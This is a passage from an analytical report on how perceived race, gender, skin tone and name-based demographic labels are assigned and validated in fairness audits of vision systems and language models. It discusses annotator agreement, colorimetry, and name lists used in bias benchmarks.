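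Benthall and Haynes do not think ignoring race solves the problem. A system that ignores race will still learn from an unequal society, and without racial statistics nobody can measure the result. They therefore see a dilemma and offer two ways to reduce the harm.

One option is to record who assigned each label, when and in what circumstances, so that readers treat the label as a classification made on a particular occasion, not as a fact about the person. This takes little effort, and with such a record ProPublica's readers would have known what the Broward County labels meant.

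The other is to look for segregated groups without using racial categories at all. The usual measure of segregation, the dissimilarity index, requires them:

D = ½ × the sum over all districts of |wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B|

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of White and Black residents in district i, and W and B are the totals for the city. D ranges from 0 for no segregation to 1 for complete segregation. If 80% of White residents and 20% of Black residents live in the north of a city, and the rest live in the south, D is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. Benthall and Haynes would instead have an algorithm search for groups that live apart, using data on people's appearance, class and ancestry. Designers could then require a system to treat those groups alike.

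Hanna and colleagues agree with much of the criticism but reject this solution. Groups based on where people live may not be very useful for studying courts or schools. People would probably read the new groups as races anyway, as many customers of genetic testing companies do with their ancestry results. Race already affects how people treat each other, so replacing it with something similar doesn't address the problem.

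Their reply is persuasive for audits. If guards follow customers because they see them as Black, an auditor can't show this without using the category "Black". The alternative might also involve judging people's looks, since Benthall and Haynes suggest taking data on appearance from photographs. Their objection is still a good reason to keep individuals' labels private and delete them after the audit.

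### Misgendering and missing categories

*The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) examined 58 papers on automatic gender recognition, software that assigns a gender to people in photographs or videos. According to Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people*, more than 90% of the papers treated gender as binary and more than 70% treated it as unchangeable. Of the papers that focused on gender, more than 80% treated it as purely physical.

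Under these assumptions, a trans woman is a man by definition, and a more accurate classifier would only apply that definition more consistently. Researchers have proposed using such classifiers to trigger an alert when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a toilet or changing room. Keyes concludes that no system can be trans-inclusive if it defines people's gender without their consent.

Developers can use gender labels collected for an audit to train software that keeps people out of toilets, and listing a trans woman as male in a public dataset misgenders her whatever the dataset's purpose. Perceived labels are safer when they describe an impression ("most viewers took this person for a man") and are kept within the audit.

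Keyes also gives a reason to doubt that labels based on faces capture everyday perception. Sociologists have found that people judge each other's gender partly from posture, dress and voice, and afterwards justify the judgement by citing physical features.

Khan and Fu point out that lists allowing only one race per face leave out multiracial people and can hide bias against particular ethnic groups. A defender of perceived labels could answer that strangers use crude categories too. If a guard sees a man with one Black and one White parent as Black and follows him for that reason, "Black" is the right label for that encounter.

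This answer works only for harms that he shares with other people who receive the label. It doesn't help an auditor find out whether people of mixed race suffer because others can't tell what race they are. Similarly, if annotators label a non-binary person "woman", any mistreatment that person suffers for being non-binary is counted in the figures for women and can't be identified separately.

### When an illegitimate label is still useful

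Dong and Wang accept most of the case against gender prediction. They call a prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and they think every gender prediction does so to some degree. A prediction may still be permissible if it serves a purpose that justifies the restriction, such as exposing discrimination that researchers have no other reasonable way to detect.

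Dong and Wang borrow a distinction from the writer Julia Serano between traditional sexism, which targets women and femininity, and oppositional sexism, which targets people who depart from gender norms, including trans and non-binary people. They argue that imputed gender can validly measure traditional sexism, because such sexism often depends on whom others perceive as a woman. Imputed gender is unsuitable for measuring oppositional sexism, because sorting everyone into men and women hides the people who suffer most from it.

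They do allow one partial exception. People who visibly depart from gender norms can face hostility whether or not they are trans, and observers could record that departure. Such a label would still miss a trans man whom everyone perceives as a man until an employer sees his old documents.

Their employment examples distinguish too sharply between valid and invalid labels. They treat gender perceived from online photographs as valid for studying discrimination by online recruiters but invalid for studying wage differences, and they treat self-reported gender as the reverse. But the two labels agree for the great majority of people, so either should give a similar figure for women as a whole. Employers' perceptions may also affect wages. The choice of label matters much more for people whose perceived and self-reported gender differ, and for them the wrong label could reverse the result.

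Of the three cases Dong and Wang consider, generated images raise the fewest problems. Invented people have no gender identity that a label could contradict, so an audit can measure only their perceived gender. Labeling them still does some harm, because counting every long-haired figure as a woman reinforces the idea that women have long hair.

Films show real actors, whom a label can misgender. Researchers have used software to label the gender of faces frame by frame and compare men's and women's screen time. Perceived gender is relevant to these studies, but audiences also perceive it through voices and the way characters address each other. One of the studies used the label "androgynous" both for frames with several genders and for frames where the model was uncertain, so its figures for that group are a poor measure of androgyny. Dong and Wang suggest identifying the actors and consulting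 either their biographies or descriptions of the characters. The descriptions seem better for studying representation, since an actor and a character may have different genders.

Inferring gender from names is hardest to justify when the names belong to real people, who usually can't contest the guess. Dong and Wang consider it potentially valid for measuring a narrow concept, the gender a reader would infer from a written name. That suits a study of whether readers cite papers less often when the author's name looks female, but it is much less suitable for counting how many women publish, which depends on the authors' own gender. Combining a name list based on sex at birth with one based on self-reported gender makes the label even less valid, because it then measures neither.

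Dong and Wang warn that rejecting imputation altogether can help people who would prefer that nobody look for discrimination. When the CFPB used imputed race to look for discrimination in car lending, companies and politicians who wanted to limit its powers attacked the method as statistically invalid.

### Matching the label to the harm

Suppose a city tests software that detects street harassment in camera footage, and an auditor wants to know whether it misses more incidents when the victim is a woman. Harassers choose their targets by sight and see the whole body moving, so the auditor should show annotators the footage and ask whether a passer-by would take the victim for a woman. A non-binary person whom a harasser took for a woman belongs in that group, even though self-reported gender would leave them out. To find out how often the software fails trans people, the auditor would also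 need to ask victims about their gender.

An auditor studying disease or death rates needs self-reported race, because the population figures come from people's answers to the census. Suppose 10,000 people in a state describe themselves as American Indian and 100 of them die in a year. If officials fill in the death certificates by appearance and record only 60 of the dead as American Indian, the death rate will seem to be 0.6% instead of 1%. But if the auditor suspects that doctors give Black patients less pain relief, she needs to know which patients the doctors saw as Black.

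Face unlock on a phone involves no human observer. The software compares the face in front of the camera with a stored one, and it may fail because of dark skin, poor light, glasses or a headscarf. An engineer looking for the cause needs labels for those physical conditions. If the company wants to know whether its phones lock out Black customers more often, it can recruit testers and ask them their race.

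Perceived race is a poor answer to both questions, because it adds an annotator's judgement that plays no part in unlocking the phone. Hanna and colleagues suggest that observed race and phenotype in a sense merge for computer vision, since such a system can process only visible features. The phone does receive only visible features, but an annotator's choice of "Black" or "Latino" also depends on the list of options and the annotator's own assumptions. If the auditor has only old photographs, perceived race could still serve as a rough first check, and a large gap between groups would be a reason to recruit testers.

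## Does labelling skin tone avoid the problems of labelling race?

Auditors of vision systems often label skin tone instead of race. A camera records reflected light, and dark skin reflects less of it, so a dark face can be harder to detect in a dim room whatever the person's race. Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) point out in *Skin Deep* that many models locate people in a picture by detecting skin. Racial categories vary between societies, which was one reason Buolamwini and Gebru recorded skin type in *Gender Shades*.

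Race labels can also hide differences within a group. *The Unceasing Significance of Colorism* (Monk, 2021) argues that comparisons of Black and White Americans obscure inequality between people with lighter and darker skin. *Unveiling the Cosmic Race* (Woo-Mora, 2022) found that people with darker skin had lower household incomes and fewer years of schooling across 25 Latin American countries. If a system treats light-skinned Black women well and dark-skinned Black women badly, an audit that sorts people only by race can't detect the difference.

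### How auditors measure skin tone

The Fitzpatrick scale began as a way to predict sunburn. According to *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies*, doctors in 1975 asked "persons with white skin" how they reacted to the sun in order to choose the first dose of ultraviolet light for psoriasis patients. People with type I skin always burn and never tan. Types V and VI, for people with brown and black skin, came later. Annotators can't see in a photograph how easily someone burns, so a Fitzpatrick type in an image dataset records the annotator's impression of skin colour on a six-step scale.

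Even people's own ratings are a weak guide to their skin colour. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2024) measured 1,747 volunteers with a colorimeter, a handheld device that lights a small patch of skin and records its colour, and had them rate themselves on several scales. Measured colour and race together accounted for only 30% of the variation in their self-rated Fitzpatrick types. Similar factors accounted for 57% of the variation in their ratings on a scale that Monk designed.

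The Monk scale has ten shades, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), and annotators choose the closest. Google adopted it in May 2022, according to Harvard Gazette's *Teaching algorithms about skin tones* (2022). *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of two image generators, notes that people with darker skin in particular find the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than the alternatives. But an inclusive scale may still be inaccurate. Cook and colleagues found that Monk's five lightest shades were further from the measured skin of the people who chose them than the matching shades on a scale from their own laboratory. They add that the method behind Monk's ten colours is not public.

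Software can also calculate skin tone from the pixels of an image. The usual measure is the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

Here L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b* runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). If the skin in a portrait has an L* of 60 and a b* of 18, the angle is arctan(10/18), or 29°, which falls in the "intermediate" band (28° to 41°). Angles above 41° count as light or very light, those from 10° to 28° as tan, from −30° to 10° as brown, and below −30° as dark.

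The weakness of this method is that pixel colors depend on the camera and lighting as well as the skin. Cook and colleagues compared pictures of eight people taken on the same day with three cameras, and one camera made their faces about 22 units darker on average than another did. If that difference lowered L* in the example from 60 to 38 and b* stayed the same, the angle would drop to −34° and the same person would count as dark. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (Weir, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared angles from magnified photographs of patients' skin with colorimeter readings. Agreement was between 0.00 and 0.19 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

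Measuring skin directly avoids the effects of room lighting, but different devices can give different results. Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues measured the foreheads of 52 people with two commercial devices for *Seeing Skin Tone Differently* (2026). Each device gave nearly the same result when it measured a person twice, but one returned angles about 36° lower than the other on average. Draft US guidance on testing pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, requires at least 12.5% of participants to have an angle below −50°. Two of the 52 people (4%) had an angle below −50° according to one device and nine (17%) according to the other, so the group would meet the requirement with only one of the devices.

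The typology angle also ignores a third component of colour, a*, which runs from green to red. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, therefore measured hue as well as lightness:

hue angle = arctan(b* / a*) × 180/π

A low hue angle means redder skin and a high one means yellower skin. Two people with an L* of 60 and a b* of 18 have the same typology angle, but if one has an a* of 10 and the other an a* of 15, their hue angles are 61° and 50°. Thong and colleagues drew the line between yellow and red at 55°, so they would classify the first person's skin as yellow and the second's as red. By their measure, only 6% of the 30,000 portraits in CelebAMask-HQ, a popular dataset, showed skin that was both dark and yellow.

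Annotators' labels hardly reflect differences in hue. Cook and colleagues estimated that the largest difference in hue between any two of their volunteers would change a self-rating by little more than one step on the Monk scale. Auditors who care about hue therefore need pixel measurements, which a yellowish lamp can distort. Thong and colleagues accept this because they want to measure the skin colour in the image a model receives, not the person's true colour. That makes sense for an engineer looking for the cause of an error, but less sense for an auditor who wants to know which people the system fails, because a light-skinned man in a dark room may end up in the dark-skinned group.

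### How far annotators agree on skin tone

Researchers who label skin tone rarely document the work fully. Barrett and colleagues reviewed 50 computer vision papers from 2017 to 2022 and found only nine that described their procedure in detail, analysed uncertainty and reported how many people had each tone. Eight papers did not name the scale they used. Four used racial terms as skin tones, which brings back the categories that skin tone is meant to replace. One of these four sorted skin into "Caucasians", "Yellows" and "Blacks".

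Barrett and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 165 participants labelled six pictures each. Each participant used either the Fitzpatrick or the Monk scale, arranged from light to dark or from dark to light, and saw pictures of either faces or skin conditions. Most of the skin-condition pictures did not show a whole face. Participants marked the lightest and darkest tone they considered plausible for each picture, so the researchers could measure each participant's uncertainty as well as the disagreement between participants.

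Participants agreed more about faces than about the other pictures. Neither the choice of scale nor its order significantly affected agreement, but participants generally marked narrower ranges when the scale ran from dark to light. The evidence for this order effect is fairly weak, because its p-value was 0.029 and the researchers tested six effects on uncertainty. Chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 16% of the time. Participants' own skin tone had no significant effect, but 78% of them were White, so the experiment had little chance of detecting one.

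Annotators may agree more when they can see a face because they are used to judging faces. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the face's clues to race may also increase agreement. If annotators guess a person's skin tone partly from their race, they may agree more but measure skin tone less accurately.

Schumann and colleagues could check accuracy as well as agreement because Monk, a co-author, supplied reference labels. Their dataset contains 1,515 pictures of 19 people, taken in good and bad light, whose skin tones cover the whole Monk scale. They recruited five photographers in India and five in the United States. They chose photographers because dermatologists in a pilot were more likely to try to judge the skin under people's clothes. They also hired trained annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana, and five people in each country labelled every picture. The table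 compares each group's median label with Monk's.

| | Within one step of Monk's label | Average distance in steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Photographers in India** | 88.9% | 0.78 |
| **Photographers in the US** | 83.4% | 0.84 |
| **Crowds in five countries, combined** | 94.7% | 0.78 |

Coming within one step is a lenient standard. Two people choosing at random from ten shades would come that close 28% of the time, and annotators in one country could label everyone a step too dark and still score 100%. Labels did differ systematically between regions. For one person, the photographers in India tended to choose shades 3 to 5, while those in the United States tended to choose 5 to 7. The crowds' labels also differed significantly between countries, both for the 19 people and for 86,809 faces from Open Images.

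Schumann and colleagues therefore recommend at least ten labels per image instead of the usual three, with two from annotators in each of five geographic regions. They think one label per region is probably enough for well-lit images. They also suggest hiring annotators from the region where a system will be used, if the auditor knows it. This can conflict with hiring across regions. For a system used in Ghana, Ghanaian annotators may best reflect how people there see skin tone, while a mixed group would allow comparisons with audits elsewhere.

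Even with detailed instructions, annotators often choose different shades for the same person. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) gave annotators a ten-page protocol that told them not to infer skin tone from race or lighting. On a sample of 1,000 people, 100 for each Monk shade, annotators matched each other exactly 38.8% of the time and came within one shade 88% of the time. If they used all ten shades about equally often, chance agreement would be 10% and kappa would be about 0.32, not much better than the 0.24 for six skin types in PHASE. Matias and colleagues call the agreement excellent because they use a statistic that treats near misses as minor. That statistic is reasonable for an audit comparing people near opposite ends of the scale, but the labels are a poor basis for comparing shade 5 with shade 6.

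Merging shades makes the labels more consistent, but *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) warns that it can hide bias. Suppose shades 6 to 10 are merged into one "darker" group, and a face detector misses 2% of people with shades 6 to 8 and 20% of people with shades 9 and 10. If people with shades 9 and 10 make up a tenth of the group, the detector misses only 3.8% of the group as a whole.

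### How perceived race affects skin tone labels

Cook and colleagues tested whether people judge skin tone independently of race. They asked 1,523 raters to judge photographs of four Black and four White people, some of whom had similar measured skin lightness despite their different races. About half the raters used the Monk scale, and they rated the White people about 2.1 steps lighter than the Black people, after the researchers adjusted for measured skin colour. Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters all showed this pattern, and the lightness of the faces in the photographs did not explain it.

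Hiring more diverse annotators would not remove an error that all groups share. Cook and colleagues dispute Schumann and colleagues' suggestion that a diverse team overcomes bias, though it can still balance out regional differences. Agreement with Monk's labels can't show that annotators ignored race, because he also saw people's faces in the photographs he judged and may have made the same error as the crowds.

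The estimate of 2.1 steps is uncertain because it is based on just eight people's faces. Only two pairs allowed a close comparison between a Black and a White person, and the statistical model used five characteristics to explain the ratings of those eight faces. Lip colour can also affect how light skin looks, so part of the gap may come from facial features rather than a judgement about race. However, White volunteers also rated their own skin about 1.2 Monk steps lighter than Black volunteers with the same measured skin colour did.

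Human raters were much better than pixel measurements at allowing for differences between cameras. The measured lightness of the eight faces varied by about 23 units between cameras, but the ratings changed only as much as they would for a real difference of 5 or 6 units. Auditors face a trade-off, because lighting can distort software measurements of skin tone and race can influence annotators' judgement.

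### When skin tone can stand in for race

Suppose a light-skinned Black woman and a tanned White woman have exactly the same skin colour according to a colorimeter. Guards in a shop follow the Black woman more often because of the race they perceive. If annotators make errors like those in Cook and colleagues' experiment, the results might look like this:

| | Black woman | White woman |
|---|---|---|
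| **Measured lightness (L*)** | 50 | 50 |
| **Annotators' label on the Monk scale** | 6 | 4 |
| **Visits on which guards follow her** | 30% | 10% |

An auditor who groups customers by measured skin tone would put both women in the same group and miss the difference in treatment. An auditor who used the annotators' labels would see a difference in treatment between shades 6 and 4 and might conclude that the guards were reacting to darker skin. If the shop then trained software on the guards' decisions, an engineer who trusted that conclusion might adjust the cameras' exposure, but that would not stop the software from learning to flag Black customers.

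Skin tone is the better label when colour itself causes the problem. Weir and colleagues ran a melanoma classifier on 587 benign skin lesions and found higher average risk scores for Monk shades 8 and 9, so patients with dark skin may get more false alarms. The Black patients in the study ranged from Fitzpatrick type IV to type VI, and a single racial label would have hidden that variation. The scores differed more clearly between Monk shades than between Fitzpatrick types, although this may partly be because the Monk scale's ten steps allow larger differences between groups.

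Researchers disagree about using skin tone as a proxy for race when they have no race data. Thong and colleagues write that it may serve as one, because race is protected by privacy rules and often missing from datasets. Gustafson and colleagues, who labelled skin tone but not race in FACET, say that nobody should use skin tone this way.

Their warning is justified, because the measured disparity depends on who else has dark skin. Suppose guards follow 30% of customers they see as Black and 10% of everyone else. If half the darker-skinned customers are Black and half are South Asian, the guards follow 20% of that group. If 5% of lighter-skinned customers are Black, the guards follow 11% of them. The disparity is 9 percentage points by skin tone, compared with 20 by perceived race. In a neighbourhood with more South Asians, the skin tone disparity would be even smaller, even if the guards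 behaved the same way. A large gap by skin tone is still a good reason to investigate racial discrimination, but a small gap is weak evidence against it.

Some recent studies record both race and skin tone. *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (2025) treats them as separate variables for basketball players, coaches and referees. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) examines skin tone among generated people classified as Black.

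## How are race, gender and age labelled or signalled in text?

Auditors of language models often have only text to work from, without a face or voice. They sort text by group in several ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose an online comment reads "My Muslim neighbour shovelled our drive again, bless him" and is signed Emily Walsh.

| Task | Example | What the label can support |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelling the groups a text mentions** | Annotators mark the comment as mentioning a Muslim and a man | Whether a filter wrongly removes comments about Muslims |
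| **Guessing who wrote it** | Readers guess that the writer is a woman in her fifties | How readers see the writer |
| **Choosing a name that signals a group** | An auditor changes the signature to Lakisha Washington | Whether a system responds differently to the two names |

None of these labels comes from the writer, so none is direct evidence of how a system treats members of a group. A filter could handle comments about Muslims well but still delete too many comments by Muslims, for example because it scores Arabic phrases as hostile.

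### The groups a text mentions

Civil Comments is a collection of nearly two million comments from a discussion platform that closed in 2017. Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, had annotators rate the comments for toxicity and label the groups referred to in 450,000 of them, according to *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that annotators answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?", and that each group's score is the share of annotators who chose it. If six out of ten choose "female", the comment scores 0.6 for that group. An auditor who needs a yes-or-no label has to pick a cut-off.

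According to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, the annotators labelled each comment without seeing any comment it replied to. A reply such as "Send them all home" under a comment about Mexicans would therefore probably get no Latino label, and an auditor would count it as mentioning no group.

Jigsaw wanted the labels because toxicity classifiers had learned to associate words such as "gay" and "Muslim" with abuse. One of Borkan and colleagues' measures is the probability that a classifier gives a random toxic comment that doesn't mention a group a higher score than a random harmless comment that does. A result of 0.90 for comments about gay people would mean that in one pair out of ten, a harmless comment like "I took my gay brother to dinner" scores as more toxic than the toxic comment. The measure doesn't use the writer's identity.

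### Guessing who wrote a text

Two experiments tested how well people can guess a writer's gender and age from tweets alone. For *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014) built an online guessing game in Dutch and replaced the names in the tweets to hide who had written them. For *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016) paid US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to guess.

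| | Nguyen and colleagues | Flekova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Writers** | 200 | 2,607 for gender, 826 for age |
| **Source of the reference labels** | Annotators who searched the writers' profiles | The writers themselves |
| **Tweets shown per writer** | 20 to 40 | 20 |
| **Guesses per writer** | about 210 | 9 |
| **Gender correct, individual guessers** | 71% | 75.7% |
| **Gender correct, majority vote** | 84% | 85.8% |
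| **Average age error, individual guessers** | 5.8 years | 7.3 years |
| **Average age error, mean of all guesses** | 4.8 years | 6.1 years |

The Dutch reference labels are themselves perceived labels, although the annotators could consult the writers' Facebook and LinkedIn accounts as well as their tweets. The American experiment is a better check because it used self-reports, and its results for gender are nearly the same.

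The American workers agreed on gender much less than annotators do when they can see a person (kappa was 0.40, compared with 0.89 for the photographs in PHASE). They also tended to misjudge the same writers. If each worker had independently had a 75.7% chance of being right about each writer, the majority vote of nine workers would have been right about 96% of the time instead of 85.8%. Accuracy hardly rose after the fifth vote, and the Dutch players reached only 84% even with 210 guesses per writer.

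Most of the shared errors came from exaggerated stereotypes. Men in the American sample wrote more about sport, politics, business and technology, and women more about feelings, shopping, housework and beauty. But the workers treated these topics as stronger evidence of gender than they were, so they would tend to mislabel a woman who tweets about basketball. In the Dutch game, 77% of 181 players guessed that a 16-year-old boy was a girl after reading his tweets, which contained typed hearts and the word "loveyou". He mostly wrote to female friends, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that he had adapted to their style.

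Guesses about age were poor. In the American experiment, guessing the sample's average age for every writer would have given an error of 8.6 years, only 1.3 years more than the workers' error. The Dutch players probably did better because 121 of their 200 writers were under 20. Both groups underestimated the ages of older writers, starting in the Dutch game with those in their late twenties. Nguyen and colleagues point to research showing that people between 30 and 55 use the most standard language, because they face the most pressure at work to conform. A 35-year-old and a 50-year-old may therefore write much alike. The American workers also took anger as a sign of youth, although it was unrelated to the writers' real ages.

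Models trained on perceived labels learn these errors. Flekova and colleagues trained one classifier on the workers' majority labels and another on the same writers' self-reports, then tested both on new writers. The classifier trained on perceived labels recognised 79% of the men, while the one trained on self-reports recognised 86%.

A guess about an author's race, gender or age based on their text is the right label for studying how readers treat people they know only through their writing, such as how moderators treat anonymous posters. It is a poor basis for comparing a filter's error rates for women and men, because many women who write about sport would be labelled as men.

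Some datasets label writers almost entirely from information other than their writing. *Arap-Tweet* (2018) describes a collection of Arabic tweets whose annotators guessed users' ages from profile photographs, used a Microsoft website that estimates age from a face, and looked up users' education on LinkedIn. They replaced any user whose age they could not label, so the dataset leaves out people who reveal little about themselves.

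### How a name becomes "Black" or "female"

Auditors often use a name to signal a group, because they can change it and leave the rest of a CV or prompt alone. In the best-known example, a 2004 field experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers nearly identical CVs under different names. CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more invitations to interviews. Latanya Sweeney's *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013) explains that Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth records from 1974 to 1979 and picked the names with the highest ratio of frequency in one racial group to frequency in the other. Sweeney merged their list with others to get 63 first names for a test of online advertising.

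Newer lists draw on other records. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used three published lists, drawn from mortgage applications, voter registration files and a survey of how people perceive names. It added each name's gender share from US Social Security records and kept the 50 names most strongly associated with each combination of race and gender. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025) relied only on perception, using the 40 first names that respondents had classified most consistently in surveys by the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis. It paired these with the surname Washington or Becker, but left out Denzel Washington because of the actor.

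The race that survey respondents associate with a name can differ from the recorded race of the people who have it, especially when one group is much larger than the other. *An Email Experiment to Identify the Effect of Racial Discrimination* (2019) used the Florida voter file, in which 8.2 million people describe themselves as White and 1.7 million as African American. If 0.1% of the White voters and 0.5% of the Black voters had a certain first name, it would be five times as common among Black voters. But 8,200 White people and 8,500 Black people would have it, so someone who guessed "Black" from the name would be right only about half the time.

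A surname can strengthen the signal. Suppose 0.2% of the White voters and 0.6% of the Black voters have a certain surname, and that first names and surnames are independent within each group. The first name is 5 times as common among the Black voters and the surname is 3 times as common, so the full name is 15 times as common, and about 76% of the voters who have it are Black.

The email experiment, which tested whether lawyers treat potential clients differently by race, used this method to choose twelve names spanning nearly the whole range from White to Black. Most audits instead apply a cut-off and treat every name above it as equally Black. An audit that uses only the most distinctive names can't show how a system treats Black people whose names White people also use.

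Gender labels require a cut-off too. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Miaoran, a name that a prediction tool might rate as 60% female. If that rating is right, an analyst who labels 1,000 authors called Miaoran as women mislabels 400 men. If she drops uncertain names instead, she loses many Chinese authors, because many Chinese names no longer indicate gender when written in the Roman alphabet.

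### Race and class in the same name

Readers often fail to recognise the race or ethnicity that a name is meant to signal, even when the name is carefully chosen. According to *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), Gaddis found that people perceived Black first names as Black 75.0% of the time on average, and 82.5% of the time when he added a Black surname. They perceived Hispanic first names with Hispanic surnames as Hispanic about 90% of the time.

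How strongly a name signals race also depends on the social class of the parents who choose it. Gaddis found that names common among highly educated mothers signal race more weakly than names common among less educated mothers of the same race, as *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports. An auditor who picks the Black names that readers recognise most easily therefore tends to pick names that less educated mothers choose, and employers may be reacting to class. If she picks names that highly educated Black mothers choose, fewer readers will think the applicant is Black.

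Readers may not know how educated the mothers are in families that use a given name. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), an audit of AI housing recommendations, points out that Gaddis's 2017 study measured the perceived race of each name but not its perceived class. Crabtree and colleagues studied perceived class in 2022. The housing audit took its names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's list, and the names for the two races were not matched on mothers' education. Of the 18 names for one race, 11 were in the top quarter for their race on this measure, compared with none of the 14 names for the other.

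Class associations can be worth studying for their own sake, but on their own they are not evidence of discrimination. If a model links a surname with an elite university, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) counts that as a status association, but the model may not make better decisions for people with that surname.

### Asking raters what the names signal

Auditors can test the names they use by asking people which group they associate with each one. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, a study of Anthropic's model Claude 2.0. They gave the model 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa, and varied the person each decision was about. The prompts either stated the person's race and gender or gave a name and pronouns. They used a language model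 to generate ten first names for each combination of race and gender, then added surnames, mostly common ones from the US census.

The raters judged 198 completed prompts. They had to say which race or ethnicity, and then which gender, most people would associate with the name alone.

| Intended group | Raters' answer matched |
|---|---|
| Asian | 100% |
| White | 100% |
| Hispanic | 87% |
| Native American | 75% |
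| Black | 58% |
| **All races** | **84%** |
| Non-binary | 39% |
| **All genders** | **76%** |

Tamkin and colleagues blame the low figures on ambiguous names such as Jada Williams and on unfamiliar ones such as Ocean, which was meant to signal a non-binary person. The problem is less serious for gender, because the prompts also contained pronouns, which the raters had to ignore.

When the prompts used names, the model slightly favoured every non-White group over White people, but the difference was not statistically significant for Black people. The rater check suggests that the model may have failed to recognise many of the Black names, so this result does not show that it treated Black and White people alike.

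In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) used more stereotypical names and got almost perfect recognition. Their benchmark tests language models on decisions about hiring, lending and medical triage, using profiles that differ only in the name. It has 30 names, such as Greg Walsh, Lakisha Washington and Jose Rodriguez, with five for each combination of gender and race (White, Black or Hispanic). Ten volunteers and four models from three companies rated every name without seeing a profile.

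| | Ten people | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceived race matched the intended race** | 100% | 100% |
| **Kappa for race** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Kappa for gender** | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| **Black names rated as lower status** | 56% | from 0% to 93%, depending on the model |
| **White names rated as lower status** | 0% | 0% |
| **Hispanic names rated as foreign-born** | 95% | 70% for one model, 100% for another |
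| **Familiarity of Black names, from 1 to 5** | 3.0 | 2.4 and 2.9 for two of the models |

The perfect scores for race show how stereotypical the names are, but the researchers recruited the ten volunteers themselves, so Americans in general might not recognise every name. The models' answers are even weaker evidence about human readers, because a model may have learned the same associations that the benchmark is meant to measure.

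The other rows show what else the names signal. The volunteers rated White and Hispanic names at about 4.0 each for familiarity, higher than Black names. If a model gives Lakisha Washington a lower score than Emily Walsh, it may be responding to race, class or how common the name is. Morla and colleagues therefore treat any disparity as a response to all of these signals together. They don't interpret results for Hispanic names as effects of race, because the volunteers nearly always rated those names "foreign-born".

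It is unclear how far status is separate from race here. Some names may suggest a poor family in themselves, but the volunteers may also have recognised a name as Black and then assumed the person was poor. That assumption is one way racial discrimination works, so an auditor who matched names on perceived status would remove part of what she wanted to measure.

Class did not obviously explain the benchmark's hiring results. White men's names got the lowest scores in all four comparisons that remained significant after correction for multiple testing, although no rater had linked White names with low status. The gaps between the highest and lowest groups were only 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. Pronunciation might have contributed, because the volunteers found White men's names slightly harder to say on average than the other groups' names. When Morla and colleagues removed the names with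 the surname Schroeder, including Geoffrey Schroeder, the hardest name to say, the direction of the difference stayed the same in three of the four comparisons.

### Should auditors use names as stand-ins for identity?

Gautam and colleagues argue that researchers should never infer a real person's identity from a name. Nobody can know how often such guesses are wrong without asking the people concerned, and the error rate for one population may not apply to another. They cite Lockhart and colleagues, who compared name-based tools with self-reports from nearly 20,000 authors of social science articles. The tools mislabelled fewer than 10% of people who called themselves White, Chinese or Korean, but between 55% and 75% of those who called themselves Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern and North African.

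A name's associations also depend on place and time. Andrea is usually a boy's name in Italy and a girl's name in Germany, where Kevin suggests a lower social class. People also change their names, for example when they marry or transition. In one survey, half of the gender-nonconforming respondents who had changed their names had picked a gender-neutral one. Mistakes about someone's name or gender can hurt them. Gautam and colleagues describe public datasets of researchers in their own field that list trans scientists under former names or the wrong gender.

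An auditor who sends a model two CVs with different names can accept all of these objections, because her applicants are invented and she needs to know only what the name signals to the model or the employer. Gautam and colleagues largely agree. They accept studies of what models associate with names and of how people perceive names. But they consider experiments with invented people only "marginally acceptable", because these reinforce the idea that a name reveals who someone is.

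This defence works only if the auditor's conclusion is about names. Salinas and colleagues found that several language models gave the least favourable advice about people whose names are associated with Black women. They describe this as an effect of names and do not claim to have measured the effect of race itself. An effect of names may still amount to what US law calls disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages one group without a sound justification.

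To say how Black applicants fare overall, an auditor would also need to know how many of them have recognisably Black names. If a model scores applicants with such names 10 points lower, and a fifth of Black applicants have one, the average reduction across all Black applicants is 2 points. *Fairness Is Not Enough*, an audit of CV screening, checked separately whether models could detect the signal in the names and whether the names are associated with the intended groups in the population. The audited models classified the names as intended, and population data confirmed the association.

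### Signalling age

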